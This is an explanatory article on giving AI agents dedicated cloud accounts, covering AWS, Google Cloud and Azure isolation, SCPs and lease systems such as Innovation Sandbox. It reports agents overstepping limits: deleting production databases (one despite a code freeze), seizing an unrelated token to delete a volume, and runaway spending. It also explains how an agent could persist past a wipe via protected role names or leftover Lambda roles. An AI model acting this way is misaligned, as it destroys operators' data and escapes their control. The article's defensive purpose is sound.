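# Dedicated Cloud Accounts for AI Agents: Limiting Spending and Damage

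## Cloud accounts, and why an agent might be given its own

A cloud account lets a customer rent computing from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The account holds the virtual machines, databases and stored files the customer creates (the "resources"), along with the rules on who may use them, and the bill lists their cost under that account. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, can create and delete these resources much as an engineer can. One way to limit what an agent can spend or damage is to give each agent or task its own account, with a budget, an end date and no default access to anything else the customer owns.

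Companies have long kept sandbox accounts, which hold nothing that production depends on, for their developers to experiment in. Giving an agent its own account adapts this practice. Agents are now a large enough group of users that cloud providers design for them. "We think about agents as the customers," AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the news site SiliconANGLE before the company's annual conference in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*).

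### The DN42 bill

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026), describes the best-documented case of an agent overspending in the cloud. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members link their machines to practice the routing technology of the real internet. On May 9, 2026, an agent under the name JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could build an index of the network. It said it had until the following week, when the AWS key from its operator would expire.

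The operator had given the agent full access to AWS. To scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, the agent chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, plus load balancers (which spread traffic across machines) and Lambda functions (short programs that AWS runs on demand), according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. AWS's specifications list 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory for each machine. The agent then applied its deployment template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole set each time. About a day later, the operator noticed that AWS had charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month rented server could have done the job.

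The repetition probably mattered more than the choice of machine. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* lists the largest machine in the same family at $8.617 an hour. The m8g.12xlarge is a quarter of its size, so it should cost about $2.15 an hour. Five of them would cost about $10.80 an hour, or roughly $260 a day. The actual bill was 25 times as much. Load balancers, functions and network traffic account for some unknown part of the difference, but a single copy of the five machines would have been only an annoyance.

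Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements, and that nobody outside knows whether the operator had set up any budget alert. InfoQ treats the episode as a failure of AWS's billing guardrails. It is safer to conclude, as Kelly does, that no effective control was in place and that a configured one may or may not have helped. The key had an expiry date, but it was about a week away and the money was spent in a day.

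### From a request to a charge

A person can create a cloud machine by clicking through a web page, and a program can create one by sending a request to the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of addresses at which the provider's computers accept commands. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) explains that every task in a cloud ends up as a series of API calls, whether the user works through the web page, a command line, a code library or a template.

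On AWS, for example, a program starts machines by calling RunInstances. It specifies a machine type and the number of machines, then signs the request with a credential, a secret that proves which identity is calling. AWS checks the signature and that identity's permissions. If the permissions allow the request, AWS starts the machines and returns their identifiers, but not a price. A single request can start one machine or twenty, within the quotas AWS sets for each account.

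A template lists a set of resources, and a tool such as AWS's CloudFormation makes the calls to set them up. Updating an existing set (a "stack") from the template changes only what differs, but launching the template as a new stack builds everything a second time. That duplication fits the operator's explanation of the DN42 bill.

The simplest credential is a static access key, which works for anyone who has a copy until somebody revokes it. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally spent $10 to $15 a month on AWS until attackers took static keys from one of its machines and ran up $14,000 in a day on AI models. A role removes the need for a permanent key. On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily, using credentials that expire automatically, usually within hours. In Google Cloud and Azure, "role" means only the set of permissions, which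 an administrator grants to an identity. The permission check works the same way whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request.

Charges begin when a resource starts running. AWS bills machines by the hour or the second, with a minimum of 60 seconds, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, and an idle machine costs as much as a busy one. AWS multiplies usage by the listed price, adds up the charges for each account and bills the customer. Charges can take up to a day to appear in the billing data, so a machine may run for hours before anyone can see there what it has cost.

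### Accounts, projects and subscriptions

AWS defines an account as a container for resources and a security boundary. Every resource carries the ID of the account that owns it. Users and roles in the account can access its resources within the limits of their permissions, and identities from other accounts have no access unless someone explicitly grants it. AWS also allocates costs by account by default.

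A customer with several accounts can join them into an organization with shared billing and central policies. One of them, the management account, runs the organization and pays its bill. The administrator can group the other accounts into organizational units and attach a service control policy (SCP) to a unit. The SCP sets the maximum permissions that any identity in those accounts can have. Google Cloud and Azure have the same general structure but use different names.

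| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of isolation and billing | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Groups above it | Organizational units | Folders | Management groups |
| Top of the hierarchy | Organization | Organization | Microsoft Entra tenant, with a root management group |
| Inside the unit | Resources | Resources | Resource groups, which hold the resources |
| Who pays | The management account | A billing account that the administrator links to the project | The billing account that the subscription belongs to |

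The match is imperfect. A Google Cloud project has its own cost total but no payment method, and many projects can share one billing account. Azure customers can divide a subscription into resource groups, which lets them separate two tasks without opening a second subscription, though the separation is weaker.

AWS has also recently made the terminology more confusing by using "project" to mean an account bundled with settings for sharing it. It uses the term this way in a new sign-up process that is so far open to a limited number of customers.

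### Sandbox accounts before agents

Developers want to try services that their company's security team has not yet approved, and the security team does not want them doing it next to customer data. AWS's guidance on sandbox accounts describes a trade in which developers get broader permissions and agree to work within guardrails. Many companies ban customer data from the sandbox. They usually isolate its network from their others, and they often shut resources down after a fixed number of days, since a sandbox that nobody cleans can become an undocumented production system. The guidance leaves open whether a single developer or a small team should hold each account. It does note that individual accounts make cost reports simpler and the owner of a resource much easier to find, advantages that apply directly to agents.

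Lending and cleaning accounts by hand is tedious, so companies have automated both. Optum, an American health-services company, released the Disposable Cloud Environment (DCE), open-source software that lends out AWS accounts from a pool. DCE's *Concepts* defines a lease as one named user's temporary access to an account, with a budget and an expiration date. When the lease expires or spending exceeds the budget, DCE deletes everything in the account and returns it to the pool.

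AWS published its own version, Innovation Sandbox on AWS, in May 2025. It does much the same through a web interface and costs about $65 a month to run. According to AWS's *Create temporary sandbox environments with configurable security and spend monitoring controls* (2025), it only recycles accounts the customer already has, and does not open or close any.

Optum and AWS designed for human teams. DCE's default lease lasts seven days, which suits a developer building a prototype but is far longer than an agent needs for a twenty-minute task. Still, their designs already included most of what an agent's account needs: a named holder, a budget, an end date and a cleanup.

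### What changes when the holder is an agent

Engineers who click through a web page have time to notice a mistake, but agents mostly skip the web page. Yang and colleagues tested prototype agents on models that are now long outdated, and even then the one that used the command line needed only 1.6 steps on average to create virtual machines, compared with 46 for the one that clicked through web pages. When a deployment goes wrong, an agent can repeat it at any hour, as fast as the provider's rate limits and quotas allow.

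Agents also run in parallel. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 worth of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, before anyone noticed. The paper extrapolates from this single case that ten or more such agents at once could cost over $100 an hour. That figure is a guess, and it covers only model fees, not the cost of any cloud machines the agents start.

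An agent may also rent resources without considering whether the cost is reasonable. Most engineers would hesitate before renting 240 processors to index a hobby network. An agent can look up prices, and a careful operator can instruct it to, but the API doesn't require this. Agents sometimes do more than they were asked. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it and also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested.

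Nobody has measured well how common this is. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget. This shows that DN42 was not an isolated case, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody counts the runs that went fine. People are also poor judges of these costs. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) relays an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. The difference between agents and human developers is one of degree, though it is large.

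InfoQ advises running each agent workload in a dedicated account because restrictions are easier to impose there. In a shared account, an SCP that forbids large machines would also block the team that needs them, unless the administrator wrote and maintained exceptions for that team.

### A limit on spending and a limit on damage

A dedicated account is supposed to limit both what the agent can spend and what it can damage. These two limits depend on different mechanisms, so a customer can easily get one without the other.

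A dedicated account limits damage by restricting what the agent can access. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, after acknowledging the instruction not to touch production. No technical control enforced that instruction. If the agent had held credentials only for an account with no production database, the same command would have failed. A budget would not have prevented the deletion, because deleting a database costs almost nothing.

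The boundary protects only resources outside it. According to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, code in one of AWS's new projects can by default reach every resource in that project and none in other projects. Customers on the paid plan can also set a monthly spend limit of $20 or more on a project. If a team sets a $20 limit but keeps its only copy of its customer records in the project, the limit caps the bill, but any code in the project can still reach the records by default.

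In the DN42 case, by contrast, giving the agent its own empty account would have left it nothing of value to delete but would not have reduced the $6,531.30 in charges. The agent could still have started the same machines, and the charges would have reached the same card, because one account in an organization pays the costs of all the others. To reduce the bill, the operator would also have needed an enforced budget, a low quota, or an SCP that blocked the large machines.

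## What the account boundary stops, and what crosses it

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything that one mistake or stolen credential can damage. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's blast radius depends on which credentials it holds, which files it can open, which networks it can reach and which services will act on its behalf. A warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of this access. Moving the agent to its own cloud account limits what its cloud credentials can reach, but does much less to limit the other kinds of access.

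### How AWS checks a request between accounts

Suppose an agent in account A tries to delete a file from a storage bucket in account B. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes two separate checks, which work like this:

1. The agent signs the request with its credential, which identifies it as a caller from account A. AWS finds that account B owns the bucket.
2. AWS checks the rules in account A. The policy attached to the agent's identity has to allow this action on this bucket, and no cap on that identity can rule it out.
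3. AWS checks the rules in account B. The policy attached to the bucket has to name the agent, or account A as a whole, and allow the action.
4. If both checks succeed, AWS deletes the file. Otherwise it returns an error.

A new bucket has no policy, so the check in account B fails. Even if an administrator in account A gave the agent full permissions on every resource, AWS would still refuse the request. Only someone with authority in account B can grant access to the bucket. A mistake made entirely inside the sandbox account therefore can't expose a production account that has granted the sandbox no access.

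AWS illustrates the rule with a developer called Carlos, whose own account gives him full control over the files in another account's bucket. The bucket's policy lets him read and write files but leaves out deletion. He can therefore create and edit files there but can't delete them, because both accounts have to allow each action. (Editing can do damage too. If an agent overwrites a file, the old contents are gone unless the bucket keeps earlier versions.)

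Identities in account A can also take on a role in account B if someone in account B has created the role and named who may use it. An agent that takes on the role gets temporary credentials for account B and can do whatever the role permits there.

### Two workloads in one account

Inside a single account, permission in either the user's policy or the resource's policy is usually enough for access. Tutorials Dojo's *How AWS IAM Handles Conflicting IAM Policies*, a training page, explains that a user with no policy of their own can open a bucket if the bucket's policy grants them access. A user whose own policy grants access can open a bucket that has no policy. Roles and encryption keys follow stricter rules. An explicit denial in either policy overrides any permission.

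| Caller's policy | Bucket's policy | Same account | Different accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows | No matching rule | Allowed | Refused |
| No matching rule | Allows | Allowed | Refused |
| Allows | Allows | Allowed | Allowed |
| Denies | Allows | Refused | Refused |
| No matching rule | No matching rule | Refused | Refused |

Suppose an administrator wants to let an agent delete its own buckets, but types an asterisk, meaning every bucket, instead of listing them. The asterisk also lets the agent delete production's buckets if they are in the same account, but gives it no access to them if production has its own account.

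Administrators can write narrower rules using tags, which are labels attached to resources. A policy might let the agent delete only resources with its own tag. This works as long as every resource has the right tag, the agent can't change the tags, and the type of request supports such a condition. Separate networks inside the account can stop the agent's machines from connecting to the production database, but they don't stop the agent from deleting it, because the delete request goes to AWS's API rather than to the database.

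The permissions an agent needs for ordinary building work make this harder. The DN42 agent, for instance, deployed Lambda functions, and every Lambda function needs a role to run under. An identity that can create roles and freely choose their permissions can make itself an administrator of the account. An AWS permissions boundary, which caps what an individual identity can do, can prevent this, but somebody has to apply it correctly to every role the agent creates. In a dedicated account, an agent that makes itself an administrator gains control only of the account already set aside for its work.

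Sharing an account can cause trouble even when every permission is correct. AWS applies its quotas and API request rate limits separately to each account. An agent that starts machines in a loop can use up the quota it shares with production, and production then can't add machines when its traffic rises.

A careful team can still separate two workloads soundly within one account. AWS prefers separate accounts because administrators can then restrict access by account instead of maintaining many detailed rules. That reasoning applies especially well to agents, because the permissions they will need are hard to predict.

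### Limiting what an administrator can do

An agent with broad permissions can still start expensive machines inside its own account unless a service control policy (SCP) forbids it. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that an SCP never grants a permission. AWS allows an action only if the SCPs at every level above the account and the account's own policies all permit it.

The cap applies even to an identity with AdministratorAccess, AWS's ready-made policy that allows every action. It also applies to the root user, the original sign-in with complete control of the account. An administrator inside the sandbox account can't remove the SCP, because the customer manages it from the organization.

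AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* includes an SCP that denies RunInstances, the call that starts machines, for every machine type except t2.micro, which has one processor and 1 GiB of memory. This SCP would have blocked the DN42 agent's first attempt to start a 48-processor machine, even though the agent had full access.

The rule would still have let the agent start as many t2.micro machines as its quota allowed, and it doesn't cover load balancers or Lambda functions. AWS warns that a similar rule, which restricts new disks to one type, doesn't stop anyone from converting an existing disk to another type, because AWS checks the type the disk has before the conversion. Administrators need to test both what an SCP blocks and whether there are other ways to get the same result.

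SCPs also leave some identities and tasks unrestricted:

- Users and roles in the management account.
- Service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use to act in a customer's account.
- Identities from outside the organization. If a bucket's policy lets in a user from another company, the SCP on the bucket's account doesn't restrict that user. AWS has a separate tool, the resource control policy, that applies to the resources instead.
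- A few specific tasks. These include signing up for AWS's Enterprise support plan as the root user, and tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers pay people to do small jobs.

Both of the tasks in the last item can cost money, so an SCP can't block every way of spending it.

The management account's exemption from SCPs is easy to overlook. When a company creates an organization from its only account, that account becomes the management account, often with production still in it. The company's SCPs would not restrict an agent working there. SCPs are also unavailable to organizations that use only the shared billing features.

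### How the three providers compare

On AWS, each account has its own users and roles, and joining an organization doesn't give an account access to the other accounts' resources. The management account is the main exception. When a customer creates a member account through the organization, AWS automatically adds a role called OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which gives administrators in the management account full administrative permissions in the new account. An agent with administrator access to the management account can therefore get into every account created this way. The role doesn't let an agent in a member account into the management account.

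Wittig (2020), in *AWS Account Structure*, warns that one administrator could in theory delete all of a company's data, including the backups, and so could an attacker who took over that person's computer. Wittig therefore recommends splitting accounts among several organizations, each with 10 to 50 accounts. Wittig also advises against SCPs because engineers lose time working out why AWS has refused their requests.

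The warning about the management account is sound and a good reason to keep agents out of that account. The advice against SCPs suits agents' sandbox accounts less well. A badly written SCP on a sandbox account doesn't interrupt production. Without an SCP, an agent with full permissions can start any machine that the account's quotas allow.

Google Cloud describes a project as a trust boundary. An agent there usually works through a service account, an identity inside a project that is meant for a program rather than a person. Despite its name, a service account is not a separate account in the sense used here. By default, a customer can't attach a service account from one project to a resource in another. But the other project's administrator can grant that service account a role there, as O'Reilly's *Cross-project access* describes.

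The larger weakness is that projects inherit permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*, anyone with a role on a folder or organization has the same role in every project below it. A resource's own access policy can add to these permissions but can't remove them. If someone gives an agent's service account the Editor role on a folder to save time, the agent can edit resources in every project in that folder, including projects added later. To undo this, an administrator has to remove the grant from the folder or write a separate deny policy.

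An SCP attached above an AWS account can only reduce what identities in the account may do, while a role granted above a Google Cloud project can expand what identities may do in the project.

In Azure, subscriptions also inherit permissions from management groups, and they can share an identity directory. Each subscription belongs to one Microsoft Entra directory, and users, groups and applications from that directory can manage the subscription's resources once an administrator assigns them a role. The directory's Global Administrators can give themselves access to all of its subscriptions.

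The shared directory may not matter much if the agent only has a role in one subscription, but it matters a great deal if the agent also has permissions on the directory itself. Microsoft notes that permissions for Microsoft Graph, the API for the directory and for services such as Microsoft 365, generally apply across the whole directory. An agent with permission to change user accounts through Graph could lock people out of every subscription, even if its own subscription were empty.

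Microsoft suggests using a separate directory, or tenant, when a customer can tolerate very little risk of unauthorized access by the directory's own members, but warns in *Resource isolation with multiple tenants* that this adds management work and complexity. Creating a tenant for every agent would be a lot of work, though a single separate tenant for all experimental agents could make sense.

### What still gets through

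An account may still have old access that nobody remembers. A bucket's policy can admit all of account A instead of naming particular users. If a team once used account A and an agent takes it over, the agent can use that access as soon as it has matching permissions within the account. Some companies also write bucket policies that admit every account in their organization, including new sandbox accounts. An agent with administrator rights in one of those accounts can grant itself the matching permissions. Companies that want to keep agents away from shared data should look for these policies before creating the accounts.

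A network link between accounts can bypass AWS's permission checks. AWS checks its account policies when it receives an API request, but not when one machine opens an ordinary network connection to another. If an administrator has connected the sandbox account's network to production's, the agent may be able to reach the production database. With a database password, it could then log in and delete the tables. Companies usually isolate a sandbox account's network, which prevents this unless someone later adds a link.

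Separate accounts in an AWS organization still share a bill, and their separate quotas can make the worst case more expensive. An agent in its own account can't use up production's quotas, but each new account raises the total that all the agents can use. Ten agents in ten accounts may be able to start ten times as many machines as they could in one account.

Some limits also apply to the whole organization, including the number of accounts it can have. A system that opens an account for every task could reach that limit and leave human teams unable to open new ones.

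The account boundary also doesn't protect people outside the company. The DN42 agent's planned scan would have bothered the hobbyists whose machines it probed, whichever account it ran from. To prevent such harm, the operator has to restrict the agent's outgoing traffic, which may also stop it from downloading software it needs.

Finally, an agent may hold keys for services outside its cloud account, such as a code host, a payment processor or another hosting company. Those services check the key and apply their own rules, regardless of which AWS account the request came from.

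### Would a separate account have saved production?

In three cases from late 2025 and early 2026, people reported that an agent had destroyed part of a live system. A separate account would probably have prevented one of the losses, but it wouldn't have been enough to prevent another, and it's unclear whether it would have prevented the third.

#### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs online data courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes losing its course platform on February 26, 2026. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a different website to AWS. He used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources from written templates and records the resources it manages in a state file.

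Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate, but he put it in the existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete the duplicates.

While Claude was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. It then ran Terraform's destroy command, saying this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. The command deleted the production database, its network, its load balancers and the automatic snapshots that he had counted on as backups.

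The trouble started with a missing state file on a new laptop, a small setup mistake to which Fortune (2026) attributes the loss. It took several more steps to reach the database, and Grigorev could have stopped the agent at any of them. He accepts the blame. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded his AWS support plan to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his cloud costs.

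A separate account would very probably have prevented this loss. The new website didn't need the course database. If Claude had held credentials only for the new site's account, the old state file would still have listed the production resources, but AWS would have refused to delete them. This assumes the laptop held no production credentials that Claude could use. Grigorev says he is considering separate accounts for development and production on the new site.

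#### The AWS outage and Kiro

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025. The report cites four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had been at the center of at least one other recent disruption.

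Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief and affected only one service, Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 regions. A spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the region was in mainland China. Amazon also denies that a second event affected AWS.

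The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they first appear to. Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It disputes whether the AI deserves the blame, and the company told the Financial Times that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. An agent can make a bad choice and a badly configured role can let it carry that choice out. (Cost Explorer is also the service that customers use to look at their AWS spending, so an outage there could hide a runaway agent's costs.)

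It isn't clear whether a separate account would have helped, because neither version establishes whether the engineers meant Kiro to change the live system. If they did, Kiro needed access to production, and a separate account would have helped only if Kiro had prepared the change there for someone else to apply. If Kiro was supposed to work elsewhere, a separate account could have blocked the deletion, unless the misconfigured role also gave access to the production account. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production, which would help in either case.

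#### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its production database with the hosting company Railway. Its founder describes the loss of that data in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

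To do that, the agent searched for a Railway token, a type of access key, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The volume turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the database, which left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. When the company's customers arrived at work on Saturday, their recent reservations were missing.

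Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the agent deleted the volume with a token from the customer's machine. Railway later recovered the database. It also changed its API so that customers can undo deletions for 48 hours, as they already could on its website.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that customers couldn't restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this choice clear. Both could be partly right, because Railway offered limits on where a token worked, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe a token that could only manage domains. A token limited to the staging environment should still have kept the agent away from production.

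Giving the agent its own AWS account would have made no difference, because the database was on Railway. A separate Railway account for staging wouldn't have been enough if the agent could still read the file containing the production token. PocketOS needed to keep that token off any machine the agent used.

This case also points to a general problem with strict boundaries. The agent looked for another credential after the one it had didn't work. An agent inside a tighter boundary will be refused more often, so it matters more what other credentials it can reach.

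#### Backups in another account

At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, a single deletion took the recent backups along with the database. Each company recovered its data only because its hosting provider had a copy that the company couldn't see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the means of recovery where a failure can't damage it, and a second account is a practical way to do this. If the agent has no access to the account that holds the backups, it can't delete them, even when its job requires full access to production.

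Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform doesn't manage, along with settings that block accidental deletion. He acknowledges that someone can still turn off the deletion protection from the command line. An agent with administrator access to the same account could do that too.

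## Leases: how an account is assigned, frozen, wiped and reused

A lease ends an agent's access to its account as soon as the lease's time or budget runs out. Without a lease, the agent can still use the account after the task is over.

Innovation Sandbox on AWS is the easiest leasing system to study because the British government runs a copy and has published detailed notes on how it works. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) uses it for NDX:Try, a service that lets local councils test digital and AI products before buying them. The government announced the pilot in *We're piloting NDX:Try, a new platform to help local councils* (2026). The simplest offer, NDX's *Empty AWS Sandbox*, gives the user an empty AWS account for 24 hours and covers up to $50 of spending.

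### Requesting an account

Every lease starts from a template. According to AWS's *Manager Guide*, a manager, someone with authority over other people's leases, uses the template to set the maximum spending and hours. The manager can also set earlier points at which the software sends a warning or freezes the account. A template can include a "blueprint," a set of resources that the software builds in the account when the lease starts. If the blueprint fails to deploy, the lease ends and the account returns to the pool.

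A user picks a template and requests a lease. By default a manager has to approve the request, but the template can allow automatic approval, which AWS recommends for accounts with small budgets. Each user can have up to three leases at once by default, including requests awaiting approval. The default limits for a single lease are a budget of $5,000 and a duration of 168 hours (seven days). CDDO lowered the budget limit to $50.

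CDDO has also replaced most of the manager's work with a program. The program scores each request under 19 rules and approves any that score below 20 (CDDO, 2026). A council employee asking for a first lease would typically get 5 points for being new, 5 for a $50 budget (one for each $10) and 3 for a 24-hour lease (one for each eight hours), minus 5 for a verified government email address. The total of 8 means immediate approval. The program sends borderline requests to a person on Slack and refuses high-risk ones. Requests wait if they arrive outside business hours or when the pool is empty.

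### Assigning the account

CDDO's *Lease Lifecycle* (2026) and CDDO's *Data Flows* (2026) describe what happens after approval:

1. The software finds an account marked as available. In a single database operation, it records the lease and marks the account as active. If another request has just taken the account, the operation fails and neither record changes, so two holders can't get the same account.
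2. It moves the account from the organizational unit for available accounts to the one for active accounts. Each unit has its own service control policies (SCPs), so the move changes what anyone in the account may do.
3. It gives the holder a role in the account through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for a customer's staff.
4. It starts comparing the lease's cost and age with the limits in the template.

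The software repeats the second step whenever the lease changes state. The table combines the lease states with the policies that CDDO's *Service Control Policies* (2026) lists for each unit in the British deployment. Every account in the pool is limited to two American regions, among other shared restrictions, and the last column shows the restrictions that each unit adds.

| Lease state | What has happened | Account's unit | SCPs added in that unit |
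|---|---|---|---|
| No lease | A clean account is waiting | Available | Deny every action, except by the system's own roles and administrators |
| Pending approval, or denied | Nobody has received an account | None | None |
| Active | The holder can use the account | Active | Limit machine sizes and block expensive services |
| Frozen | The holder has lost access | Frozen | None |
| Expired, over budget or manually terminated | The wipe has started | CleanUp | None |
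| Quarantined | The wipe has failed | Quarantine | Deny every action, with the same exceptions |
| Ejected | An administrator has taken the account out of the pool | Exit | Depend on where the administrator moves it next |

The "deny every action" policy keeps an available account clean between leases because nobody can build anything in it. CDDO's documents disagree about whether the policy also applies to the CleanUp unit. *Lease Lifecycle* says it does, but the later list, which CDDO took from its live organization, shows the policy only on Available and Quarantine.

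The limits in the Active unit allow machines with at most four processors, cap automatically growing groups at 10 machines, and block several database and machine-learning services.

### What a freeze leaves running

A manager can freeze a lease manually, or the template can freeze it automatically when spending reaches a set amount or when a set number of hours remain. The holder then loses access to the account, but managers and administrators can still inspect it.

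Freezing an account removes the user's access but doesn't turn off its machines. The *Manager Guide* warns that a frozen account may still contain running resources and that AWS will bill for them, although AWS elsewhere advertises a freeze as a way of preserving work "while preventing additional spend." Five machines of the kind the DN42 agent rented would still cost about $260 a day in a frozen account.

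Programs that the holder left running inside the account continue too. Suppose an agent has created a Lambda function with a role that lets it start machines. Freezing the lease removes the agent's own access but doesn't remove that role. In the British deployment the function could then start larger machines than before, because the SCPs that limit machine sizes apply only in the Active unit. CDDO describes a frozen account as limited in practice because no user has a session there. That is a reasonable assumption about council staff but a poor one about agents, which build automated systems as part of their ordinary work. Attaching the same SCPs to the Frozen unit would fix this. (Credentials that the agent obtained before the freeze are a separate problem.)

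A freeze doesn't keep work safe for long either, because the software keeps checking frozen leases against their limits and wipes any that go over. For example, if a lease with a $50 budget freezes at $40 while machines costing $2 an hour keep running, the account would reach its budget about five hours later. The software would then delete the work the manager had meant to examine, though hourly checks and late billing data would delay this somewhat. A manager who needs more time has to stop the machines, raise the budget or have an administrator eject the account from the pool.

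Still, a freeze gives people time to investigate before the evidence disappears. The Disposable Cloud Environment (DCE) has no freeze stage. Its accounts are ready, leased or not ready, and a lease that exceeds its budget goes straight to deletion. Deletion is better when an agent has merely overspent, because it removes the machines that are costing money. If the agent has done something nobody understands, it would be better to freeze the account and stop its machines.

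### What the wipe deletes and what it misses

When a lease ends, Innovation Sandbox removes the holder's access, moves the account to the CleanUp unit and runs AWS Nuke. This open-source program deletes everything in an AWS account except what its settings exclude.

One run of AWS Nuke often isn't enough to empty an account. AWS's *Account Cleaner components* explains that some resources can't be deleted until others that depend on them are deleted, and that deleting some resources creates new ones, such as a final database snapshot. The software therefore runs AWS Nuke repeatedly until a set number of runs have succeeded. CDDO gives the default as two, 30 seconds apart, while AWS's page says three, and administrators can change the number. Each run can take up to 60 minutes and the whole process up to 12 hours.

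After three failed runs, the software moves the account to quarantine. The current version also checks that the account is clean after the last run and quarantines it if it isn't. AWS's *Account lifecycle* adds that an account can go directly into quarantine if the software finds it in the wrong organizational unit. An administrator then has to remove whatever is left and restart the wipe. AWS warns that quarantined accounts may still contain resources that cost money.

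According to AWS's *Administrator Guide*, wipes usually fail because of resources that other AWS services, such as the logging service CloudTrail or the threat-detection service GuardDuty, have placed in the account on behalf of the whole organization. AWS Nuke cannot delete these resources, so the administrator has to add them to the list of things to skip. These failures usually happen when an account first joins the pool, since every new account is wiped before anyone can lease it.

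AWS Nuke can delete only the kinds of resource it supports. Anything else would stay in the account for the next holder and might add to the bill. CDDO therefore uses an SCP to limit users to the 130 to 140 services that AWS Nuke can clean up. This is a sound rule for agents too, though it will sometimes block a new service that a task needs.

The wipe has to leave in place the roles that the software uses to manage the account and those that the sign-in service uses to let the next holder in. AWS Nuke identifies most of these by name. An agent with broad permissions could in principle hide a role from the wipe by giving it a protected name, so a separate SCP stops holders from touching most of the protected names.

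But the two lists don't match exactly. AWS Nuke skips OrganizationAccountAccessRole, the role through which the management account controls a member account. In CDDO's documents, only an optional SCP stops holders from changing that role (*Terraform SCP Management*, 2026). If an agent with permission to edit the role let in an outside identity, the change would survive into the next lease. Anyone leasing accounts to agents should compare the two lists and protect every role that the wipe skips.

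The wipe also can't remove anything stored outside the account, such as an old bucket policy in production that still grants the account access. CDDO found a harmless example in each account's web console preferences, such as favorite services and color theme. AWS Nuke can't reach them, so CDDO wrote a separate script to clear them.

### When the holder is an agent

As of December 2026, there is no known published case of an agent holding a lease in Innovation Sandbox or DCE. In the closest examples, people hold the leases. For instance, law students at the University of Sheffield used Innovation Sandbox to build an AI agent for their legal advice clinic. AWS also publishes "skills," or reusable instructions, that help AI coding assistants work with Innovation Sandbox.

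Ordinary software already does much of what an agent would need to do. One of CDDO's programs assumes a role in a newly leased account and builds a demonstration system there before the user arrives. Others read lease records and approve requests through the leasing software's API. The main obstacle for agents is that the leasing software is designed for human leaseholders.

#### Who holds the lease

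Innovation Sandbox files each lease under a user's email address and doesn't let users share leases. The user has to exist in IAM Identity Center. In the British deployment, users also have to enter a code from their email each time they log in (Nesbitt-Smith, 2026, *ADR-0001*). An agent could do this only if it had its own mailbox or access to a person's, and access to a person's mailbox would be a much larger risk than the cloud account.

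If an agent uses its operator's identity, the agent's actions go on the operator's record. CDDO's approval program adds 5 points to a request for each lease on which the user went over budget in the past 30 days, so an agent that exceeded three budgets in that time would add 15 points to its operator's next request. This makes the operator accountable, but the record no longer shows whether the person or the agent overspent. The limit of three leases per user would also be a problem for anyone running a team of agents.

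Giving the agents a shared address causes a different problem, because CDDO's program uses an AI model to look for group mailboxes and treats them as suspicious. A first request from a shared government address, for $50 and 24 hours, would score 48 if every matching rule applied, compared with 8 for an individual. The program also penalizes anyone who makes more than two requests an hour, and the eighth request in an hour would get 30 points for that alone. Both rules make sense for people, but they would flag normal behavior by agents.

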